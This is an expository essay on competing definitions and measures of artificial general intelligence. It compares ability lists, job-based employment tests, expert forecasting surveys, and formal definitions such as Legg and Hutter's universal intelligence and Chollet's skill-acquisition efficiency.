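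Hendrycks and his colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because these depend partly on a machine's "actuators or sensors", but they do not apply this rule strictly. One of their speed tests, drawing as many circles as possible with a computer mouse in 20 seconds, measures motor control. The rule still allows tests of physical knowledge. In one visual test, the machine must work out which way a zip should move to close a suitcase, and in another it must judge whether the events in a video are physically possible.

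### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it carried nothing over from one session to the next. Developers can compensate by giving a model its earlier conversations to reread or by letting it search a database of notes. Hendrycks and his colleagues call such methods "capability contortions". They object that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails once the record covers weeks of work. They also argue that searching for facts does not replace learning from experience.

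This is partly an objection to how a system remembers. They say they want to know whether a system has the underlying human ability, whereas Morris and colleagues would look only at what it can do. The two approaches would lead to the same verdict on a system whose notes failed after a month, but might lead to different verdicts on one whose notes worked perfectly.

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Hiscott examined the other losses in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text rather than pictures. Enlarging another set of visual puzzles, without changing their logic, also made models do much worse. GPT-5's missing points for reasoning may therefore come largely from poor vision. In working memory, it got full marks for text, and all six points it lost were on tests with images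 or sound.

The framework therefore lowers a system's score several times for a single weakness, once under vision and again wherever a test uses pictures. Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge that the domains depend on one another. Giving a model the same puzzles in words as well as in pictures would be a better test of whether it can reason.

OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra since GPT-5, but the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 results in August 2026. The Center for AI Safety also uses the definition to track the industry's progress on its AI Dashboard, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5's score profile to represent advanced AI in a mathematical model of how AI might change human thinking.

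Newer models would almost certainly do better. In 2025 Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He expected ordinary engineering to solve most of the remaining problems and only long-term memory to need a breakthrough. In a later note shared with his and Hiscott's article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

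In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd guesses that a system could score 100% and still fall short of AGI because some abilities are hard to test. His examples of what AI did badly in 2026 include organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. Both tasks take days and involve other people, so short tests of separate abilities do not capture them well.

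The total can also hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and his colleagues point out that a system could score 90% without being able to store any new long-term memories, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also warn that their example questions are in English and not culturally neutral, and that their list leaves out abilities such as the bodily skill in Gardner's theory.

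### Ten faculties and a sample of people

A score of 100% in *A Definition of AGI* represents someone who has mastered everything in all ten domains, which is more than most people with a university degree have done. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind object that such efforts lack robust comparisons with real people. Their own framework, from March 2026, has three stages:

1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that nobody can train a model on the answers, and an independent party should check them.
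2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults who have finished secondary school, with the same instructions and tools.
3. Compare the system with these people on each faculty, and show the results as a profile.

The ten-faculty framework draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as tests of individual differences. This broader evidence is an advantage because factor analysis tends to miss abilities that nearly everyone has. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting a habit). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. *A Definition of AGI* has no separate domain for attention, metacognition or social cognition.

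The paper shows profiles for three imaginary systems and no results for real ones, because the researchers did not think existing tests were good enough. Too few tests covered attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests in other areas were public.

The choice of tools also affects the results. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together. But a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has not shown that it can remember one. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving people the same tools as the machine. This makes the comparison fair, but if both can search the internet, the test no longer measures memory.

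The generation faculty includes "thought generation", the production of private thoughts that guide decisions. Burnell and colleagues concede that this may be impossible to observe, so it may also be impossible to test. The faculty also includes motor control. A system must reach the threshold on all ten faculties, but Burnell and colleagues haven't specified how much motor control should count. If it counts heavily, a chatbot without a body can never qualify, however well it speaks and writes, but if it counts for little, a robot with very poor control of its hands could qualify.

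*Humanitas ex machina*, an essay on human benchmarks, criticises the list for omitting creativity and giving too little prominence to empathy, analogy, morality and the sense of one's own body. The complaint about analogy is wrong, since analogical reasoning has its own entry. But the list has no entry for empathy, only for working out what other people feel, and none for sensing the position of one's own limbs. The essay adds that such lists reduce human intelligence to what people can do at a computer. This criticism fits *A Definition of AGI* better than DeepMind's framework, which at least mentions control of a body.

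### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to help governments judge what AI means for work and education. The indicators rate AI on nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from level 1, for tasks that AI has already solved, to level 5, for full human equivalence.

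The OECD includes manual skill and robotics because many jobs involve physical work. A government that wants to know what AI can do in a hospital, for example, has to consider lifting a patient as well as reading a scan. The psychologist Patrick Kyllonen had thought movement less relevant to machines. The OECD went against his advice on this but followed it in having no scale for speed or hearing.

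Experts used written descriptions and published evidence to judge that AI in late 2024 had reached level 3 on the OECD's scales for language, creativity, vision and knowledge, and level 2 on the others. These ratings are older and much less precise than GPT-5's scores. A level is easy for a minister to understand, but it covers a wide range of tasks, and two experts could reasonably disagree about which level a system has reached. The OECD does not add the nine levels together, so readers can still see a weak result in manipulation when the result in language is strong.

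### Speed, creativity and character

The table compares how the five proposals treat the most disputed capacities.

| Capacity | Adams and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor control | Listed | Not required | Left out, except moving a pointer | Listed under generation | Two scales |
| Touch and smell | Listed | Not listed | Left out | Mentioned without detail | No scale |
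| Speed | Not listed | Not listed | One of ten domains | Measured separately | No scale |
| Social skill | Listed | Suggested for tests | Spread over several domains | One of ten faculties | One scale |
| Creativity | Listed | Suggested for tests | Only the production of ideas | Only some component abilities | One scale |
| Behavioural tendencies | Motivation and emotion | Not listed | Left out, except making things up | Measured separately | No scale |
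| Consciousness | Not listed | Not required | Not listed | Not listed | No scale |

Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty because it depends on hardware and the network connection as well as on thinking. They still want testers to record it for every task, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is useless. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a full domain, with ten tests worth one point each. GPT-5 earned points only for reading, writing and arithmetic, where it is much faster than people. It was slow with images and sound, and it sometimes reasoned at length about trivial questions.

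One of the two groups leaves out movement because it depends on the machine's hardware, but includes speed, which also depends on hardware. The other leaves out speed for the same reason but includes movement. A consistent rule would separate skill from hardware for both abilities. For speed, testers could count the steps a system takes rather than the seconds.

Burnell and colleagues say that touch and smell could both help a system that cooks or works in a factory, but they give no details because they are unsure how much these senses matter for intelligent behaviour. They add that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

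Burnell and colleagues doubt that testers can measure creativity objectively, because people disagree about whether a new idea is any good. They think testers can still measure abilities that contribute to it, such as producing varied ideas and switching between ways of thinking. *A Definition of AGI* allots up to six points for producing ideas, words and sketches, and GPT-5 received four. Neither framework tests whether a system can identify which of its ideas are worth pursuing.

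Social skill appears in some form on every list. *A Definition of AGI* divides it among several domains: empathy comes under common sense, reading faces under vision, and understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning. DeepMind's list also includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception. A list of what people can do would be incomplete without deception, even though it is undesirable in an AI. Morris and colleagues lean towards testing dangerous abilities, provided that testers do it in a safe environment. A test of deception has to distinguish a model that can't deceive from one that can but refuses, and refusing should not lower a model's score for ability.

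DeepMind's framework leaves a system's tendencies to a separate set of tests, which would cover traits such as how readily it takes risks and how well it follows human values. The closest *A Definition of AGI* comes to testing tendencies is the four points it gives for not inventing facts, and GPT-5 earned none of them. Inventing facts is partly a failure of memory and partly a tendency to answer when it would be better to admit ignorance.

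There is some evidence against using human tests to measure tendencies in machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites research that ranked language models by their answers to psychological questionnaires and then by their behaviour in corresponding tasks. The rankings did not agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. The paper argues more broadly that a score describes how a system did on a particular test, and that using it to predict what the system will do elsewhere requires separate evidence.

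Initiative is also missing from some lists. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that *A Definition of AGI* excludes autonomous agency and does not make clear whether a system can qualify if it acts only when prompted. Burnell and colleagues include setting and keeping goals among the executive functions. The difference matters to an employer, because an assistant who does excellent work but never starts any is less useful than the ten domain scores in *A Definition of AGI* would suggest.

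None of the lists includes a test for consciousness. *Humanitas ex machina* objects that DeepMind's researchers never ask whether a system can suffer, which matters more to its moral status than being good at physics. That is true, but the researchers were trying to measure ability. Deciding how to treat an AI system would require a different list, which would probably include some capacities that human babies and animals share.

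### Abilities that people do not have

A list based on people can also mistakenly include things that people cannot do. *A Definition of AGI* awards up to three points for generating images and short videos, and GPT-5 received two. One task is to make a short video of somebody typing. A well-educated adult is supposed to represent 100% on this test, but would lose points here. An adult can film such a scene or draw it badly, but cannot produce a video directly from a description.

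Burnell and colleagues describe native image generation and sensing distance by laser (LiDAR) as abilities that AI has and people lack. They leave both off their list for now, though they expect to need a way to include such abilities later. But they do list text production, even though people need a pen or keyboard to write just as they need a pencil to draw. It is therefore inconsistent to count producing text as a human ability and producing images as one that people lack.

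People take in text through their eyes or, with braille, their fingers, while a language model receives it as numerical codes for words and pieces of words. The model never has to pick out letters on a page, but the codes make some tasks harder, such as spelling. Burnell and colleagues include this form of input, which they call "text perception", because so much of what current models can do depends on it. Their minimum standard is that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it.

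The same rule would work for pictures. A system would meet it by showing a scene at least as clearly as a person can with ordinary drawing tools, and would get no credit for producing a photograph or a film. Most people would be easy to beat, since Morris and colleagues judged in 2023 that the image generator DALL-E 2 already made better pictures than most people can draw, even though it often gave hands the wrong number of fingers.

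## Does listing jobs instead of abilities solve the problem?

A list of jobs seems easier to write than a list of abilities, because governments and employers already keep lists of jobs. It also avoids arguments about whether touch or creativity is part of intelligence, since a machine must have whatever abilities the jobs require.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, who helped build the wheeled robot that *Life* described in 1970, proposed an *employment test* in 2005 to replace Turing's imitation game. To pass it, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson would measure progress toward passing by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 jobs, reproduced by the Foresight Institute, includes computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counsellor. He took them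 from America's Job Bank, a catalogue of more than 1,500 jobs according to his 2008 lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

Nilsson expected some colleagues to complain that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. Humans do all of them, so his answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" At least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly physical, so his standard includes manual skill, which *A Definition of AGI* leaves out.

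The test has two advantages. The people who compiled the catalogue had no stake in whether AI would pass. Employers also already judge whether people do their jobs acceptably, so testers don't have to invent a pass mark. O\*NET, a more detailed list from the US government, breaks occupations down into tasks. The version used in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) has 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks.

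Testing a machine on such a list is harder than writing the list. MIRI suggests giving the machine a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's licence. Probably no single person could pass them all, but MIRI thinks many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each. It also thinks a machine with general intelligence could train much faster. The OECD chose just 13 tasks from six occupations for its own trial, described in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*. Even these required new ways of collecting experts' ratings, because real jobs take place in unpredictable surroundings and are often unfamiliar to computer scientists.

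The fraction of jobs also depends on how much each job counts. If $a_j$ is 1 when a machine can do job $j$ acceptably and 0 when it can't, and $w_j$ is the job's weight, the fraction is

$$F = \frac{\sum_j w_j a_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

A list of jobs does not determine how much each job should count. If every job title has the same weight, a machine that could replace geographers would represent as much progress as one that could replace retail salespeople, even though the United States has fewer than 2,000 geographers and more than three million retail salespeople. Weighting by the number of workers would make the geographers almost irrelevant, while weighting by total wages would favour well-paid occupations.

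The list of jobs also needs a date. Nilsson later specified that machines only need the *capability* to automate jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. Automation itself removes jobs from the list. Machines replaced lift operators, for example, so a machine gets no credit for that work under a current catalogue of jobs. If testers always used the latest catalogue, machines could take over one occupation after another and still score badly on whatever remained.

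The fraction of jobs does not show whether one general system or a bundle of narrow programs, like MIRI's "Kludge AI", did them. Nilsson himself wanted researchers to build general systems that people could teach to do any job.

### Unpaid work and the human body

Nilsson's sample leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care and housework, equal to two billion people working eight hours each. The sample still covers many of the abilities involved, because nannies, cooks and cleaners do similar work for pay. But nannies go home in the evening, and they don't have to make decisions about the same child for 18 years as parents do. The closest paid job is probably foster care.

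Leaving out unpaid work also has odd results. If two neighbours paid each other for childcare, it would join the list even though nobody had learned anything new. A list weighted by wages would count the neighbours' work but give zero weight to the same work when parents do it at home.

A list of paid work can also include too much. Nutrition researchers pay volunteers to eat a fixed diet to measure how their bodies process it. Digestion therefore counts as paid work, though almost nobody wants it in a definition of intelligence. American companies pay people for blood plasma, and in some places a couple can pay a woman to carry their child.

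Athletes are a different case, because a machine may do what they do and still be unable to replace them. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, but professional chess has survived because spectators want to watch people play. The law requires jurors to be human. AI Impacts points out that a few customers may always prefer a human waiter. It considers this preference too trivial to matter, and concludes that requiring AI to replace people in *every* economically useful skill would be too strict.

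The table separates the reason each role needs a person from the part that a machine could still do.

| Role | Why it needs a person | What a machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma donor | The product comes from a human body | Make a substitute, if anyone invents one |
| Surrogate mother | No machine can carry a pregnancy to term | Do so, if anyone builds an artificial womb |
| Volunteer in a drug trial | The researchers want to learn about human bodies | Predict some of the results |
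| Athlete | Spectators want to watch people | Run or play as well as a person |
| Juror | The law requires it | Weigh the evidence and discuss it |
| Waiter | Some customers insist on it | Take orders and carry plates |

### How definitions exempt some work

The best-known exemption comes from a series of surveys of AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define *high-level machine intelligence* as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", but tell respondents to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member.

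Telling respondents to ignore intrinsic advantages of being human works well for jurors, since it removes only the legal requirement that they be human. A machine would still have to follow the evidence and argue with the other jurors. The instruction is less clear for the marriage counsellor in Nilsson's sample. Some couples may talk openly only to someone who has felt jealousy or been through a divorce. That experience could be an intrinsic advantage of being human, which respondents should ignore, or a part of the job that the machine can't do. Pregnancy is also a hard case, because if an artificial womb is possible, being human is not an *intrinsic* advantage for a surrogate, and "every task" includes carrying a child. People who use this instruction still have to decide which human capacities count, and they have to do it for every aspect of every job.

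Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, report a 2019 survey that used a different exemption. They defined human-level machine intelligence as the point at which machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They took the tasks from O\*NET and told respondents to ignore any that law or culture reserves for humans. This exemption is easier to apply because it removes whole tasks, but it also lets a change in the law bring human-level AI closer with no improvement in the machines. If a parliament reserved medical diagnosis for doctors, for example, diagnosis would no longer be among the tasks counted.

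OpenAI's 2018 Charter avoids naming exceptions by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" allows for exceptions such as jurors and surrogate mothers. But it could also leave out all manual work, if manual work makes up less than half of the total, and the Charter gives no method for measuring the total. Falling prices make the total even harder to measure, because customers pay less for work that machines do very cheaply. That work's share of economic value may therefore shrink just as machines become good at it.

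The requirement that systems be "highly autonomous" excludes a program that needs a person to check every step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, adopts a similar definition but drops this requirement to emphasise measurable performance. OpenAI has used more than one definition. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* calls AGI "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither jobs nor money. The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports.

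Other definitions explicitly exempt physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers only occupations that are "primarily non-physical". In each, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The system is compared with how well people worked in 2025, whereas Nilsson's list gave no date for comparison.

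Under this definition, a system must succeed in every non-physical occupation, so failing at just one, such as writing novels, could disqualify it. But within each occupation it can fail at a tenth of the tasks, and these could be the most important ones. A system that did 18 of an accountant's 20 tasks well would pass in that occupation even if the two it failed were noticing fraud and telling a client about it.

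| Definition | Work that counts | Work left out | Required performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Jobs people do for pay | None by name | Acceptable |
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work | The rest, whatever it is | Better than humans |
| Grace and colleagues | Every task | Aspects where being human is an intrinsic advantage | Better and cheaper than human workers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of O\*NET tasks | Tasks that law or culture reserves for humans | Better than the median person paid to do them |
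| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Physical work | Better than a 90th-percentile professional |

Researchers who study AI's effects on work also leave tasks out, often for practical reasons. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) began with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. This excluded tasks that are mainly physical, among others, and left 11,768, or 63%. The choice makes sense in a study of language models, but the resulting percentages apply only to the remaining tasks. A model that could do half of the remaining tasks but none of the removed ones would be able to do only 31% of the original list.

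### How much wording changes the forecasts

Researchers have surveyed similar people using different definitions, which gives a rough measure of how much these choices matter. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about every *task* and others about every *occupation*. They defined *full automation of labor* as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exemption for jurors. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since all three surveys were done before 2024.

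| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations. The two groups' forecast dates were 69 years apart. The first survey had a similar gap, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that full automation of labor was forecast for "much later".

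The order of the dates is even stranger than the size of the gap. If an occupation is just a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. For any year $t$, it should therefore be true that

$$P(\text{every occupation by } t) \geq P(\text{every task by } t).$$

Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought machines were much less likely to become able to do all occupations than all tasks. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examined the raw responses and found that the median probability of this happening within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

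Grace and colleagues don't know why. People answering the occupation question had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Also, only people answering the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

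Most respondents did not name manual jobs as the last to be automated, as they should have if that last explanation were the main one. The largest group of answers, 91, was in computing and mathematics, followed by 77 in the sciences, 56 in skilled healthcare, 49 in management and 39 in the arts, media and sport. Healthcare and laboratory science do require manual skill, but none of the five largest groups included roofers or plumbers. Many of the AI researchers seem to have thought that work like their own would be among the last that machines could do.

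Another explanation is that respondents ignored the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone. In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues describe the occupation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts its wording. Their mistake shows how easy it is to misread the question this way, but it is weak evidence of how the survey's respondents read it, because language models drafted most of the study.

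Occupations may also involve more than the tasks in their descriptions. A lodging manager decides which task to do next, deals with problems that nobody wrote down and takes the blame when something goes wrong. Someone who reads "every task" as a long list of short assignments could reasonably expect machines to complete the list before they can run a hotel. In that case the inequality would not apply, and a checklist of tasks would miss part of what people do at work.

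Other changes in wording moved the dates too. Half of the respondents to the question about tasks gave the probability for a particular year, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years, while the half who gave the year for a particular probability implied 17 years. Adamczewski prefers to combine the questions about tasks and occupations, and gets a median year of 2073 using a different method of averaging. But he found that people had reported the tasks figure, 2047, far more often than the occupations figure.

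Relaxing "every task" seems to have made much less difference. The 289 researchers whose forecasts Zhang and colleagues used in 2019 gave a 50% chance that machines would do more than 90% of tasks by 2060. The 2016 survey's 50% date for every task was 2058 when recalculated in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey about every task again. Their 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance. Respondents may have thought the last 10% of tasks would be no harder than the rest, or they may have pictured "human-level AI" in general and paid little attention to the percentage.

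Forecasting websites have offered another comparison. On Metaculus, where volunteers predict future events, one question concerns the first "weakly general" AI and needs no robot. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires one unified system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for conversational programs;
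- questions in which common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, read from images of the pages;
- the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, learned in less than 100 hours of play.

A stricter question also requires the system to assemble a complicated model car. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed an estimate of October 2027 for the weaker question and June 2033 for the stricter one. By March 2026 the stricter estimate was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. The model car can't account for the whole gap of nearly six years between the October estimates, because the stricter question also has harder Turing, knowledge and programming tests. A fair comparison would use two questions that differed only in whether they required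 the model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. These dates are earlier than they would be if they accounted for the one-in-five chance that AGI will not arrive this century. With that chance included, the expert forecasts imply that the overall probability reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

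The experts gave a later date for non-physical work alone than AI researchers had given in 2023 for every task. This may be because the panel's standard requires AI to outperform excellent professionals rather than ordinary workers, and because different people answered. The choice of respondents can make a large difference. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers, who answered the "every task" question. Half of them expected AI to meet that standard by 2030, 17 years before the date in the 2023 survey. A date for human-level AI therefore means little unless readers know the definition and who answered.

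### Economic value and intelligence

An obvious objection to job-based standards is that a machine can do economically valuable work without being intelligent. Nilsson's sample of jobs includes dishwasher, and a machine already does much of that work with jets of hot water. Telephone exchanges replaced most switchboard operators with electrical switches. In both cases, engineers changed the process so that it no longer needed a person's abilities. In an OECD report, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so tests of human-level ability may be useless for predicting how useful an AI system will be.

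Pay is also a poor guide to how much ability a job takes. Employers pay more for scarce skills, and wages for the same work vary widely between countries. A shortage of plumbers could therefore change a standard weighted by pay, even if neither plumbers nor machines had become more capable.

The objection is strong against individual jobs but weaker against the complete list. Engineers could redesign dishwashing because every plate needs roughly the same treatment. It is much harder to see how they could redesign the work of a marriage counsellor, a tour guide and a paralegal without building something that understands language and people. Passing the whole test would be good evidence of intelligence, especially if the same system did all the jobs and learned some of them after its designers had finished. Failing would be weaker evidence of a lack of intelligence, since a highly intelligent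 system might fail only because it had no hands.

Supporters of job-based standards can also reply that they don't need to measure intelligence. *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job", because the answer helps people prepare for its effects. A government deciding how to fund pensions or retrain workers needs to know which jobs machines can do and at what cost, and has less use for a machine's working memory score.

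But the usual exemptions do not suit that purpose. Leaving out jurors and waiters makes sense for someone comparing abilities, because the law and customers' tastes don't affect what a machine can do. A labour ministry wants to know about those jobs, since people may keep them even after machines can do the work. It also cares about when employers will adopt AI, which the surveys' respondents were told to ignore, and about the home health aides and roofer's helpers whom the 2026 panel left out.

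## Can general intelligence be defined without a list?

Someone has to decide what belongs on a list of abilities or jobs, including whether touch or jury service counts. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by defining intelligence as a single property, such as achieving goals or learning quickly. But anyone who measures one of these properties still has to make choices, and several of those choices depend on what people can do.

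### Achieving goals in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns that idea into a formula.

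Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change strategy. They think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

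An agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi},$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment;
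- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit, so that simple environments count most;
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, the sum of its weighted rewards over all the environments.

The formula does not mention any human ability. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A simple program that remembers which actions have led to rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would do. They point out that much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the senses, so some learning algorithms might score higher than we would.

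Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing agents in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

### How the reference machine can reverse a ranking

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A programmer can describe a maze in a few characters if the language has a built-in command for mazes, but might need pages of instructions in another language. The choice of reference machine therefore affects how much each environment counts.

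Suppose there are only two environments, a number game and a maze. Agent A can expect a reward of 0.9 in the number game and 0.2 in the maze. Agent B can expect 0.4 and 0.8. On the first reference machine, the shortest program for the number game has 2 bits and the shortest for the maze has 4. On the second machine, they have 5 and 2. Agent A's score on the first machine is

$$2^{-2} \times 0.9 + 2^{-4} \times 0.2 = 0.2375.$$

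The table gives all four scores.

| Reference machine | Weight of number game | Weight of maze | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.0625 | **0.24** | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.03125 | 0.25 | 0.08 | **0.21** |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can happen. They are somewhat reassured by a theorem that switching machines changes the length of any shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, enough for one machine to imitate the other. Such a change hardly matters for a program of a billion bits. But the shortest programs have the most weight in the formula, and a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000. They still expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

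Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing. They give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, so any agent that chooses heaven scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. With a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing can get almost the highest possible score. Another reference machine gives a score near zero to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which is the most intelligent possible on its own reference machine.

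These machines are contrived. Requiring a natural machine would exclude them, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". One idea is to allow only machines that an ordinary computer can imitate with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the ordinary computer.

A more basic question is whether simple environments should count most. Legg and Hutter give them the most weight on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. The weights are odd for a comparison with people, because comforting a friend after a divorce would take an enormously long program to simulate and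 so would count for almost nothing.

Universal intelligence therefore replaces the list of human capacities with an infinite list of environments and a rule for averaging over them. The reference machine determines the weights in that average.

### Learning efficiently from a human starting point

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of skill measure the wrong thing, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or adding training data. He gives the example of an OpenAI system that learned the video game *Dota 2* from 45,000 years of play. It beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

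Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{D}{B + E} \right].$$

$T$ is a task, and the scope is the range of tasks that count. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value the tester places on solving it. $C$ is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. $D$ is the difficulty of generalising, meaning how far a good solution must go beyond what worked in training. $B$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with (its *priors*), and $E$ is the relevant new information it received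 during training.

Suppose two systems learn the same task equally well. The task has a difficulty of 0.6, and both systems start with priors of 0.1. The first needs 0.2 units of experience, so the fraction is $0.6 / 0.3 = 2$, while the second needs 0.5 units, so its fraction is $0.6 / 0.6 = 1$. The first system was therefore twice as efficient at learning the task.

The formula needs a list of tasks and a value for each. Chollet calls these values subjective, and writes that a test of human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to human experience. He thinks a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", because intelligence, like physical fitness, is general only over a certain range. Human bodies evolved in particular places, and people can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they can't survive on the surface of Venus.

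The priors are a second list. To compare a machine's learning with a person's, testers need to know what the person started with. Chollet uses a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which proposes that people are born with four kinds of assumption:

- objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact;
- some objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted;
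- space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

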